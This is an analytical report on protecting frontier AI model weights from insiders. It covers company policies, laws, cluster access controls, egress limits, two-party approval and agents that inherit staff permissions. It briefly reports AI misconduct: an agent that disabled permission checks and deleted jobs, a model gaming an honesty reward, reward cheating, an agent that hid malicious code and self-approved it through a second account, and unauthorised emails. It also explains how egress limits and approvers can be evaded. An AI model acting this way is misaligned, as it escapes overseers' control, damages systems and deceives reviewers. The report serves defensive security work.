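A private company also cannot vet people as a government can, because it may use only the sources that the law allows private employers. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether such vetting will ever be enough against a state's intelligence service. They mention classified contracts, information sharing and new laws as possible remedies. Government clearances would be hard to use instead. Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that the US process is too slow for AI companies, and that many of their technical staff, some in positions that would be hard to fill, are not US citizens.

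The draft does not provide for an outside check either. The company's own security chief or site manager would certify its secure rooms, and the task force's list of open questions includes whether such a certificate means much. The task force also describes misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider. Version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for them, although many defences against spies would also restrict a model.

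### How companies define the insiders they guard against

A company's own policy can reveal more than a standard, because it may state which people the company does not expect to stop. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 14 May 2025 ties safeguards to what a model can do. It requires a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for some models, including those that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Part of ASL-3 concerns the theft of model weights.

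The main text lists "internal employees" among the attackers that this standard should resist, along with criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including through "insider compromise". Both lists were already in the policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). In May 2025 the company kept them word for word but narrowed the meaning of "internal employees" in a footnote.

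The footnote promises "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" but puts "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. It then defines the terms:

- *Basic insider risk* comes from an insider with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- *Sophisticated insider risk* comes from an insider who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

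This definition classes insiders as sophisticated by their access, not by their skill, as the word would ordinarily suggest. A clumsy engineer with an account on the training cluster is a sophisticated insider, while a trained spy in the finance department is a basic risk unless a state has compromised them. Replacing permanent access with temporary access doesn't bring an insider within the standard, since it also excludes anyone who can request temporary access.

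Anthropic thus excludes the people best placed to steal a model from the protection it promises under ASL-3. The training researchers and infrastructure engineers described earlier are nearly all sophisticated insiders under its definition, and so are the 100, 50 and 20 people whose access RAND wanted to limit. ASL-3 and SL3 share a number, and Anthropic's policy refers to RAND's report as guidance, but Anthropic does not promise that ASL-3 will protect against the insiders who most concerned RAND at SL3.

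Anthropic still has controls on those people, but it doesn't claim that the controls would stop such a person. Under the same policy, the company expects to minimise and monitor access to weights, devote roughly 5–10% of its employees to security and related work, and have independent experts test its defences. The footnote also commits it to further improvements. Cutting the number of people who can request access would shrink this group, and each person removed would become a basic insider, whom the standard does cover.

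Anthropic excluded hostile states because its tests indicated that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That argument is hard to apply to an employee. Someone with no weapons programme could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and the buyer might be the kind of criminal group that ASL-3 is supposed to keep out.

By February 2026 the company was giving a different reason for keeping sophisticated insiders out of scope. In its risk report for that month, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), it wrote that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is more candid than the earlier judgement that the danger was small, and more worrying, because it means the company cannot prevent the danger.

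Delaney and colleagues point to a new threshold in version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which concerns AI systems that might act against the company from within. The policy therefore began to cover the model as a possible insider, and Anthropic's later roadmap also refers to both human and AI insiders. For human insiders, the February risk report kept the boundary that the footnote had set nine months earlier.

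Under the older policy, from May 2025, ASL-3 security was enough for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The next standard, ASL-4, is meant to stop theft by states. It was required only for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress or substantially help a state's programme for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could therefore have had a model able to replace its junior researchers without promising to protect it from theft by the senior staff working with it.

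OpenAI's wording is broader. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says that safeguards need to be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)" and to misaligned models, according to Delaney and colleagues. The sentence excludes no group of employees, but it also doesn't specify how much access a malicious employee might have or what would count as robust. Anthropic promises less in its footnote, but an outsider can work out whom the promise covers and could point to a theft that would show it had failed. An outsider would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken such a general commitment.

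Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) describes possible safeguards for important internal deployments with a "significant risk of the model undermining human control". This passage is about risks from the model rather than from staff. Stopping an employee from copying the weights would require different safeguards.

Some developers have weaker policies than these three companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the developers could improve a good deal by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best practice from each of its competitors would have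 scored 54%.

The study did not give insider protection its own overall score, but some of its findings are relevant. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether the people with access should have it. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a senior officer responsible for risk. Cohere scored 25% for mentioning a related role without details, and the median company scored zero. Many policies also qualify their most important commitments with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard to prove that a company has broken one.

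Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their behaviour, and looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. A company with a vague policy may have strict access rules that it prefers not to describe. A low score therefore means that the company has promised little, but is only weak evidence that it does little.

### What the law requires

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, is in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply with it.

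| Law or code | Binding? | What it asks about insiders and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Publish and follow a plan that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights |
| RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a plan that covers internal use |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Assess and reduce systemic risks, though it is unsettled whether this extends to internal use |
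| EU code of practice | Only for companies that sign | Protect against insider threats, including from models |

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty about staff access.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risks from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. It must consider whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or begins to "use it extensively internally". It must report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The RAISE Act's provisions on internal use are substantially identical, according to Delaney and colleagues.

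Neither state tells a company how many people may have access, how to vet them or where to keep its copies. Both require a company to write a plan and comply with it, but Delaney and colleagues note that there is no minimum standard for what the plan contains. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

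This gives companies a reason to promise less. Giving a 51st person access to the weights may violate a plan that limits access to 50, but a promise of "appropriate" access controls is hard to violate. Under a definition like Anthropic's of May 2025, a theft by a training engineer would not in itself show that the company had broken its commitment. Publishing the plans creates some pressure to promise more, because customers, investors and researchers can compare them, as Stelling and colleagues did.

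The European code is more direct. Companies that sign it agree to "protect against insider threats, including in the form of (self-)exfiltration or sabotage" by models. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the company. Signatories must also describe to the EU's AI Office all their security measures and how they have used a model to develop, oversee or test other models. Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign still has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

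The AI Act itself is less clear about models used only inside the company. It requires developers to deal with systemic risks from the development and use of general-purpose models, but does not specify whether this includes use by the developer's own staff. The code partly fills that gap by defining "use" to include use by the company that signed it.

Other laws limit how a company may monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the monitoring they want is feasible in California and Illinois, where privacy laws are strict. California's SB 53 also requires a plan for securing unreleased weights against insiders, so a developer there has to satisfy both kinds of law.

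### Reporting who has access

The laws leave the content of internal-use reports largely to the companies, so Delaney and colleagues proposed a common format in April 2026. They wrote it for developers subject to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the European code, and deliberately went further than any of these requires, especially on insiders.

Their format deals separately with misbehaving models and malicious staff. For each, a company has to present evidence about means, motive and opportunity. Applied to an employee, means are the person's own skills plus whatever help the internal model could give. Evidence on motive includes background checks, broken security rules and the number of people whom the company has flagged as a concern. Opportunity depends on access, and here the proposal is unusually specific. A company would report:

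- the rules for deciding who may query a model, fine-tune it or reach its weights
- the approximate number of employees and contractors with each kind of access
- how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards
- who can reach the weights of retired models that are still highly capable
- how the company records and monitors use
- the results of security tests in which an insider has help from a foreign intelligence service

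An outsider would need roughly these facts to compare a company with RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20. The item on retired models is easy to overlook, but a model that a company has stopped using is still valuable to a thief, and staff may pay less attention to its permissions.

A company would also have to present the strongest objections to its conclusion that the risk is acceptable. If something significantly undermined its earlier case, such as a serious breach, it would send the regulator a full update within 14 days. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken first, because an internal model that gives a malicious employee little help today may give much more in its next version. A company that relies on such an argument will still need good access controls eventually.

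They recommend that companies send the section on insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since details of vetting and monitoring could help an employee evade them. Companies rarely publish the results of security tests for the same reason. This is a strong argument for keeping secret what triggers an alert, but a much weaker one for withholding rounded headcounts. Publishing that between 50 and 100 people can access a company's weights would help a spy little, and it would show the public whether the company is close to RAND's proposed limits.

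## Access to training clusters and checkpoint stores

The number of people with access is hard to interpret without knowing what each person must do to reach the weights. Fifty employees who can copy a checkpoint whenever they like are a much bigger risk than fifty who can only start an approved program that reads it. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their full procedures, but they have described enough to piece together a realistic sequence of steps for gaining access.

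### From a login to a running job

A researcher who suspects that a model developed an unwanted behavior during a week of reinforcement learning might want to load the checkpoints from Monday and Friday, run both on the same 5,000 tasks and compare the answers.

An employee first has to prove who she is. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists several checks. Only devices the company manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights. Employees use hardware security keys, which respond only to the genuine login site, so a fake page collects nothing useful. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a thief who copies an employee's login token cannot use it from a home computer.

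A researcher who has logged in still needs permission to access checkpoints. That permission should cover only what she needs, such as two files for a few hours, and not the whole store. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a service called AccessManager that handles requests for permissions. Each resource has a policy that determines who may approve access to it, and permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. People who cannot find the right permission tend to ask for a broad one, so OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest narrower ones, with humans checking the suggestions.

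The next step is two-party authorisation, in which a second person must approve access. Anthropic said in *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) that it was introducing such controls. By May 2025 it had automated them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs the weights uses a security key and writes a justification, a second person authorises the request when it is made, and the permission later expires automatically. OpenAI's 2024 system also required several approvals for access to storage that held weights.

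Checking a researcher gives little protection unless the company also checks her program, because the program reads the weights. Under strict rules, she cryptographically signs each code change, which ties it to her, and a colleague reviews it. A build system then turns the reviewed code into a program and signs it, and the cluster runs only programs with that signature. Anthropic requires signed changes in the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, and verifies signatures when it builds software.

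Research code is the weak point in this step. In April 2026 Anthropic said that human reviewers saw the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. A quickly written analysis script is the kind of program most likely to go unreviewed. A stricter company would give the researcher a standard, reviewed program for running tasks on a checkpoint and let her supply only the tasks and file names.

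She then submits the job, and scheduling software starts it under the job's own service account. The program obtains the decryption key, loads the checkpoints into the GPUs' memory and runs the tasks. She never logs in to the machine running the job. The program can write only to a results folder with a size limit, and network rules block it from sending data anywhere else. At OpenAI in 2024, the software that assigned jobs to machines also restricted each job's privileges and network connections. Some riskier tasks ran behind an extra layer that separated them from the machine's operating system.

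The size limit need not stop her from comparing two checkpoints. At 1,000 words per answer, 5,000 answers from each checkpoint come to about 60 MB, well under a 1 GB limit. Even a compressed copy of the one-trillion-parameter model from the earlier illustration would need 500 GB. She gets her comparison without ever having a file of weights that she could take home. This holds only while the program behaves as its reviewers expected. If a flaw lets a specially written task run its own code, she may be able to read the weights and look for another way to get them out.

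Every step should leave a record that includes the justification, the approver's name, the version of the program, the files it read and the amount it wrote. Anthropic collects its security logs centrally and uses software to look for unusual patterns. It also plants decoys that no legitimate job needs to access.

Logs help only with the activity they cover, as an incident in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of that document, describes how an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete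 only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company's roadmap targets January 2027 for comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development, so the records are presumably still incomplete.

### Where encryption stops

The researcher's checkpoints are encrypted in storage, which mainly protects them from people who bypass the permission system. Someone who steals a disk, for example, gets scrambled data without the key. Encryption protects much less against insiders and stolen accounts, because storage systems commonly decrypt a file automatically for any account with permission to read it.

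Once a job starts on the cluster, the model's weights have to be unencrypted, because computing directly on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a frontier model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* concludes that the research infrastructure and any credentials that give access to it are therefore vulnerable to attack.

Confidential computing narrows this gap. A processor with this feature decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's administrator cannot read. Before it receives the decryption key, the processor produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. The key service releases the key only if that program is on its approved list. This would help against a cloud technician, or a hacker who has taken over the machine's operating system.

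Confidential computing would not stop an approved program from copying the weights. If reviewers have missed a line that writes the model to the results folder, the processor will run it, so the protection depends on good code review. Confidential computing also suits finished products better than research, because each new version of a program needs a new entry on the approved list. A program that answers customers' questions may stay the same for weeks, while a researcher may change an experiment ten times in a day.

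Interest in confidential computing is strong. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. By June 2024, OpenAI had included trusted computing for AI processors in its list of future measures.

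It is less clear how much developers use confidential computing. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February 2026 the company listed several candidates for ambitious security projects, including a study of whether it could adopt confidential computing throughout model research and development. In April it chose two other projects. Anthropic may use the technique in places, but it has not said that its training clusters use it.

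### How long 2 TB takes to leave

The weights must be readable somewhere, but a company can try to slow their removal by limiting the speed of outgoing connections. The illustrative model's weights take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out at 100 megabits per second, which is no faster than many home connections, would take about 44 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days.

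| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| Working weights | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Weights compressed to four bits each | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 46 days |

The limit gives the company time to notice a theft but does not prevent one by itself, and 44 hours may not be enough. A thief who starts at six on a Friday evening has the whole model by half past two on Sunday afternoon. If the copying takes 185 days, security staff have that long to find the leak, and the model loses value as newer ones are released.

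Compression cuts that time by three quarters. A thief with access to GPUs inside the cluster could cut it further by training a smaller model to imitate the large one. An imitation with 100 billion parameters at four bits each would take up 50 GB, which could be copied out in under five days even at 1 megabit per second. It would be a worse model, and training it would take a lot of computing time that somebody ought to notice. Even so, a company that bases its limit on the size of the original file leaves itself too little margin.

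RAND's cap of 1% of the weights' size per year averages about 5 kilobits per second for a 2 TB model, far below either speed in the table.

Research makes such bandwidth limits hard to keep. Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to study one layer of the model on a million tokens of text. If the layer produces 10,000 numbers per token and each number takes two bytes, the data come to 20 GB. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 44 hours if she had the whole allowance to herself, or about five weeks if twenty researchers shared it equally.

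Transferring large copies of the model between sites is a greater risk. A company that sends one 14 TB checkpoint to a second site every day needs an average of 1.3 gigabits per second. A thief with access to that much capacity could copy the 2 TB of weights in three and a half hours, or a four-bit version in under an hour. Traffic on this scale also makes theft harder to notice, because one more large encrypted transfer looks much like the others.

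Treating the two sites as one protected environment solves this problem. Checkpoints then travel over a dedicated link with a fixed destination, only one service account can start those transfers, and a much lower limit applies to all other transfers. Researchers can also analyse their data inside the environment and take out only the results. However, the second site needs the same protection as the first. That may become harder to provide, because Anthropic expects exposure to grow as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is at different stages, according to ai.rud.is's summary of its August report.

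The company also has to add up the traffic from all its machines. If it only limits each machine to 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls a hundred of them can still transfer 100 megabits per second.

Limits on how fast data can leave work best alongside limits on where it can go. By 2024, OpenAI was blocking connections from its research environment to any internet address not on an approved list. Such a list stops a simple upload to an unapproved server, but it is less effective if it includes a large cloud service where a thief can open an account. A limit on volume still applies there. Anthropic partly addresses the problem of cloud services by preventing anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

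Anthropic has never published its speed limits, so the figures in the table can't be used to estimate how long a theft from that company would take. In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress controls preliminary. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected, even after breaking deep into its systems. In documents from February and April 2026, it described the limits more modestly, as making large thefts slower and easier to detect. Anthropic reported that setting limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

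### How many people, and how many approvals

An egress limit applies to everyone, whereas access rules work by reducing the number of people who can try. Let *p* be the chance that any one person is compromised in a given year, whether through bribery, blackmail, a stolen account or a grudge, and let *n* be the number of people with access. If each person's chance is independent of everyone else's:

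*chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

*chance of at least two = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹*

With a chance of 0.1% per person, the results are:

| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | About 5% | 0.12% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes theft of a model about 13 times less likely if it takes one compromised person, and more than 200 times less likely if it takes two. In a small group, the chance of having two compromised people is roughly proportional to the square of the group's size, so halving the group cuts that chance by about three quarters. Two-party authorisation helps much less in a large group. Among 1,000 people, it only reduces the risk of theft from 63% to 26%.

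The 0.1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is even more misleading, because real attacks often compromise many people at once. Anthropic lists supply-chain attacks among its six main routes to the weights, and these include tampering with software that its developers use. If all 50 people with access install the same altered tool, the attacker compromises both the requester and the approver. Adding a 1% yearly chance of such an event raises the chance that at least two of the 50 are compromised from 0.12% to 1.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event, so reducing the group to 25 would hardly change it. Keeping approvers on different devices and software from requesters would reduce it more.

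An attacker can also use one compromised account to get another. A message from a colleague's real account about a shared project is far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. If getting the first account brings even a 10% chance of getting a second, the chance of an attacker getting two accounts in a group of 50 people is about 0.5%, four times what it would be if the compromises were independent.

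Reducing the number of people with access may also raise the chance that each remaining person is compromised, because a spy agency that had 1,000 possible targets will concentrate on the 50 who are left. If each person's chance rose from 0.1% to 2%, the group of 50 would be about as likely as the original 1,000 to include a compromised member. This is an extreme case, because shrinking the group does not make an employee with a grudge more likely to steal, and the company can watch and protect 50 people much better than 1,000.

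The calculation overstates the risk in one way, however. It counts any two people compromised in the same year, but a thief needs both at the same time, in jobs that let one approve the other's request. Permissions that expire quickly and short lists of approvers therefore make the true risk lower than the table shows, as long as the approvers do their job.

There is good reason to doubt that human reviewers will catch harmful commands. Anthropic described a similar task in its February 2026 risk report. Its coding agent, Claude Code, usually asks the user before running a command that is not on the user's approved list. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because almost every command people review is harmless, so they stop being careful. Most users also had the tool approve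 code changes and simple commands automatically.

In August Anthropic reported a comparable problem in training. Automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. People who approve requests for model weights work under similar conditions, since they may see hundreds of honest requests from colleagues before the first dishonest one. But neither example involved such requests, and approvers may take more care with them because the stakes are more obvious.

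Careless approvers remove most of the benefit shown in the second column. If approvers stop only one bad request in ten, a thief with a single account succeeds nine times out of ten. The yearly risk in the group of 50 is then about 4.4%, close to the 5% with no second person.

A system may also fail to detect that two approvals came from the same person. In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. According to ai.rud.is, it then used a second account under its control to make the change look approved. Using a second account this way would be harder inside a company that issues hardware keys in person.

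Approvers are more likely to read requests if they get fewer of them. If routine experiments run through a reviewed program with a fixed output limit, the company can approve that program once and have people review only unusual requests, such as exporting a checkpoint. It can also test approvers with fake requests that they should refuse, as many companies test staff with fake phishing emails, and count how many they refuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a figure, although it would be better evidence of the value of two-party authorisation than the existence of the rule is.

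### Anthropic's controls since May 2025

Anthropic introduced the May 2025 version of its two-party and egress controls when it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under its ASL-3 standard. They were among more than 100 security controls, most of which followed established practice elsewhere, such as allowing only approved software to run on employees' devices. The company regarded egress limits as more experimental. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range in its policy.

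The number of controls is a poor measure of their strength, because a control can have exceptions. Requiring a second person to approve every request protects a checkpoint much less if an old script can reach it without that approval. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that exceptions were sometimes vital for research, and that it added other protections to compensate.

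In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen these defences. Anthropic gave three reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was using autonomous agents on a scale that its access rules and monitoring were not built for, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

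The most important change for training clusters was to block all outgoing traffic by default. Engineers then have to request each connection, and a mistake is more likely to break an experiment than to leave an unintended connection open. Without the block, a forgotten machine can connect to the internet until somebody thinks to stop it. OpenAI had described a similar rule almost two years earlier. The difficult part is usually finding everything that depends on the old connections.

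Anthropic also cut standing access for people and software. Software accounts deserve as much attention as employees, although the calculation above leaves them out. A program can't be blackmailed, but its credentials often have to be stored on the machine where it runs, and it can't press a hardware key. Anthropic has not said how many accounts of either kind it removed or how many are left.

Other changes made it harder to move from one system to another. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolation of the environments where jobs run, and extended its monitoring of individual machines.

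This work took people away from other projects. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. OpenAI reported in August that its stricter research environments had also brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research.

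Outsiders cannot easily judge how much safer Anthropic became. Its risk documents from February, April and August 2026 list the same ten main controls, so the improvement must come from applying them more completely. In the February version, one control had a note that Anthropic had removed from the public text. By August, six had caveats that the public could not read, according to ai.rud.is. The controls may have gained more exceptions, or Anthropic may just be describing them more thoroughly to its reviewers.

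The staffing figures are more convincing evidence of effort, because moving 150 engineers is expensive and a company would not do it for appearances alone. They do not show that the defences would stop insiders. In August Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it expected to stop. That category includes anyone who can request temporary access to the weights, such as the imaginary researcher with her two checkpoints.

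In October Anthropic added goals for securing its computing platform and physically protecting data centres, as it expands its own data centres and runs more machines directly. It aims to complete a strong majority of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027.

### Why old checkpoints have to stay within reach

A company could reduce its exposure by deleting checkpoints once it no longer needs them to recover from a hardware failure. But in February 2026, Anthropic had to throw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, and it would have had a much bigger problem if it had already deleted the earlier checkpoints.

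This was the model mentioned earlier that wrote notes to an imaginary reviewer and gamed a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers. The notes had spread from training tasks that did mention a reviewer. Anthropic's staff went back to an older checkpoint and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn these habits again.

They might have tried to train the habits away, but could not have been sure that nothing remained. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, useful or not. If the company had kept only the latest checkpoint, the alternative to training the habits away would have been to repeat a much longer part of the run.

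Choosing the right checkpoint may take several attempts. If a company saves one every hour and discovers a problem after three days, it has 72 to choose from, which at 14 TB each take up about one petabyte (1,000 TB). If the problem is a habit that persists once the model has learned it, researchers can test the middle checkpoint, rule out the half in which the habit cannot have begun, and repeat, using at most seven tests.

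Seven separate permissions, each with a two-hour wait for a second approver, would add 14 hours, while a single permission for all 72 checkpoints would add two hours. If a cluster the size of Poolside's, with 6,144 GPUs, stood idle for the extra 12 hours, it would lose about 74,000 GPU-hours. So a strict company should approve the investigation as a whole, set an expiry time and log each file that the researchers open. Anthropic did its rollback before the April hardening and has not said how long a similar one would take under the newer rules.

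A rollback moves a checkpoint from the store to the training cluster without leaving the protected environment, so neither a low egress limit nor a default block on outgoing traffic slows it down. The company can let a small group choose which checkpoint to restore without letting any of them download it. The training software needs permission to save new checkpoints and read old ones, but rarely to overwrite or delete them. Removing its permission to overwrite and delete also protects the store from a faulty agent like the one that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster.

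Old checkpoints also give saboteurs an opportunity, because someone could secretly alter one and wait for the company to restore it. The usual defence is to calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when it is saved, keep the fingerprint in a separate system, and check the file against it before loading. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a related prototype, which checks that a running model's answers come from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all internal traffic between its models and their users, which caught one rare, harmless fault. Such checks can detect a swapped or altered model, but not a flaw that was already there when the company recorded the fingerprint.

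A company will sometimes need checkpoints more than three days old. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on its training tasks until late in training. In spring 2026, it also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking. Problems like these can go back weeks, and undoing them requires checkpoints at least that old. A company could keep the most recent checkpoints where the training team can restore them quickly, and move a smaller selection of older ones to an archive with tighter permissions and a longer wait for approval. An extra day's wait is a small delay for a company that must either lose three weeks of training or start again.

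## Researchers' laptops and the AI agents that work under staff accounts

Researchers usually request old checkpoints from a laptop. RAND's second security level already bans weights from laptops, but a laptop without weights is still worth attacking because it contains source code, chat messages, design documents and login tokens, which are files that keep a person signed in. Researchers also use their laptops to open sessions on the training clusters, so an attacker who controls a laptop can send commands as the researcher.

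Anthropic put employee devices first in its May 2025 list of six routes to the weights. Its examples were infected files, fake login pages and ordinary theft. It also considered attackers who break into an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment.

Suppose a researcher installs a code editor add-on that contains hidden malicious code. The add-on copies her login token, but the cluster rejects the token when the attacker tries it on another computer. The attacker therefore works through her laptop. After she touches her security key and opens a session, the malicious code can send commands through it until the session ends. The commands come from an approved device in an approved place, under the account of someone with permission.

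The attacker may not need access to the cluster. A new training method might fit into a five-page document on a researcher's laptop, and a limit on how much data can leave the cluster does not stop the attacker from emailing that document out.

### What each safeguard costs a researcher

A list of permitted software stops a computer from running any program that the company has not approved. Anthropic uses such a list together with software that looks for suspicious behaviour, and claims only that the two block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices. That claim is sensibly modest, because a list of whole programs may not stop a malicious add-on that runs inside an approved code editor. It may not stop malicious research scripts either, because a company that approves the programming language Python has in effect approved anything written in it. Researchers also have to wait for approval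 whenever they find a useful new tool.

A hardware security key adds a second or two to each login, so it takes little of a researcher's time even if she has to log in every hour. It doesn't protect a program she leaves running overnight, because the program needs a stored credential that a thief could copy.

With a remote workspace, the code and documents stay on a company server, and the laptop only displays the screen and sends keystrokes. A stolen laptop contains very little company data, and the company can wipe and rebuild the workspace at any time. The researcher needs a good connection, notices a slight delay when typing, and can't work on a plane. Malware on the laptop can still capture the screen or type into the window.

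A separate machine for sensitive work deals with that problem by having no email or ordinary web browser, so most phishing messages never reach it. But it makes even small jobs tedious. A researcher who wants to ask a colleague about an error message has to move the text from one machine to the other, and she may be tempted to photograph the screen with her phone. A separate machine is probably worth the inconvenience for the few people who administer clusters or approve access to weights, but not for someone who switches between code and conversation all day.

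Blocking the internet by default makes it harder to send stolen data out. It also cuts researchers off from the public software packages, documentation and papers they use constantly. A company can keep checked copies of common packages on its own servers, but unusual ones take longer to get. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much this isolation would reduce productivity.

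### How agents inherit a person's permissions

Most of these measures assume that a person is doing the work, which became much less true during 2025 and 2026. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier its engineers would have refused "out of hand" to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic said it made its developers more productive.

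A coding agent on a laptop often runs under the researcher's own account, so it can open any file she can and use any session she has started. Other agents run on servers under a service account, which may have permissions meant for a simpler program. The logs for her account may not show whether she or an agent gave a command, and the logs for a shared service account may not show which employee set the task.

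The number of agents matters as much as what each is allowed to do. A researcher might be allowed to read any of her company's 20,000 experiment folders, which contain results, settings and notes. That is reasonable for a person, since she often needs to check what colleagues have tried. She opens about five folders a day, so reading them all would take her 16 years at 250 working days a year.

Suppose a researcher whose account can open 20,000 experiment folders asks an AI agent to find every experiment in which a certain training setting caused trouble. The agent starts 200 other agents to share the work. If each opens one folder a minute, they finish in an hour and 40 minutes. Nobody has granted a new permission, but until then her reading speed had limited how much she could see, and no policy had accounted for that limit.

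Mistakes multiply in the same way. If one action in 10,000 is a harmful mistake, a researcher who takes five actions each working day makes one every eight years. The 200 agents take 12,000 actions an hour, so they make more than one an hour. Agents with a tenth of the researcher's error rate would still make one about every eight hours. The error rate is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on its exact value.

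The agents also give an attacker more chances. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. If the attacker hides them in one of the 20,000 folders, one of the researcher's agents is certain to open it that afternoon. The researcher herself has about a one in 16 chance of opening it in a year, and she would probably find the text odd and ignore it.

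Limits on outgoing data can fail too if the company counts agents as separate users. Under RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month, one researcher would need almost 42 years to steal a 500 GB compressed model, but 200 agents, each with its own quota, could do it in two and a half months.

Agents sometimes use inherited permissions in ways that nobody asked for. Anthropic's sabotage report of February 2026 described cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without human permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. An employee can email almost anyone from her account, and the company relies on her judgement about which messages to send, but an agent that inherits the account can send them without that judgement.

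### Separate permissions for each agent

A company can avoid much of this by giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions that its task requires:

*agent's permissions = researcher's permissions ∩ task's permissions*

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both lists. In the example, it might work like this:

1. The researcher describes the task, and a permission service drafts a list: read the 300 folders of one project, write to one results folder, and stop after eight hours.
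2. The service removes anything that the researcher may not do herself.
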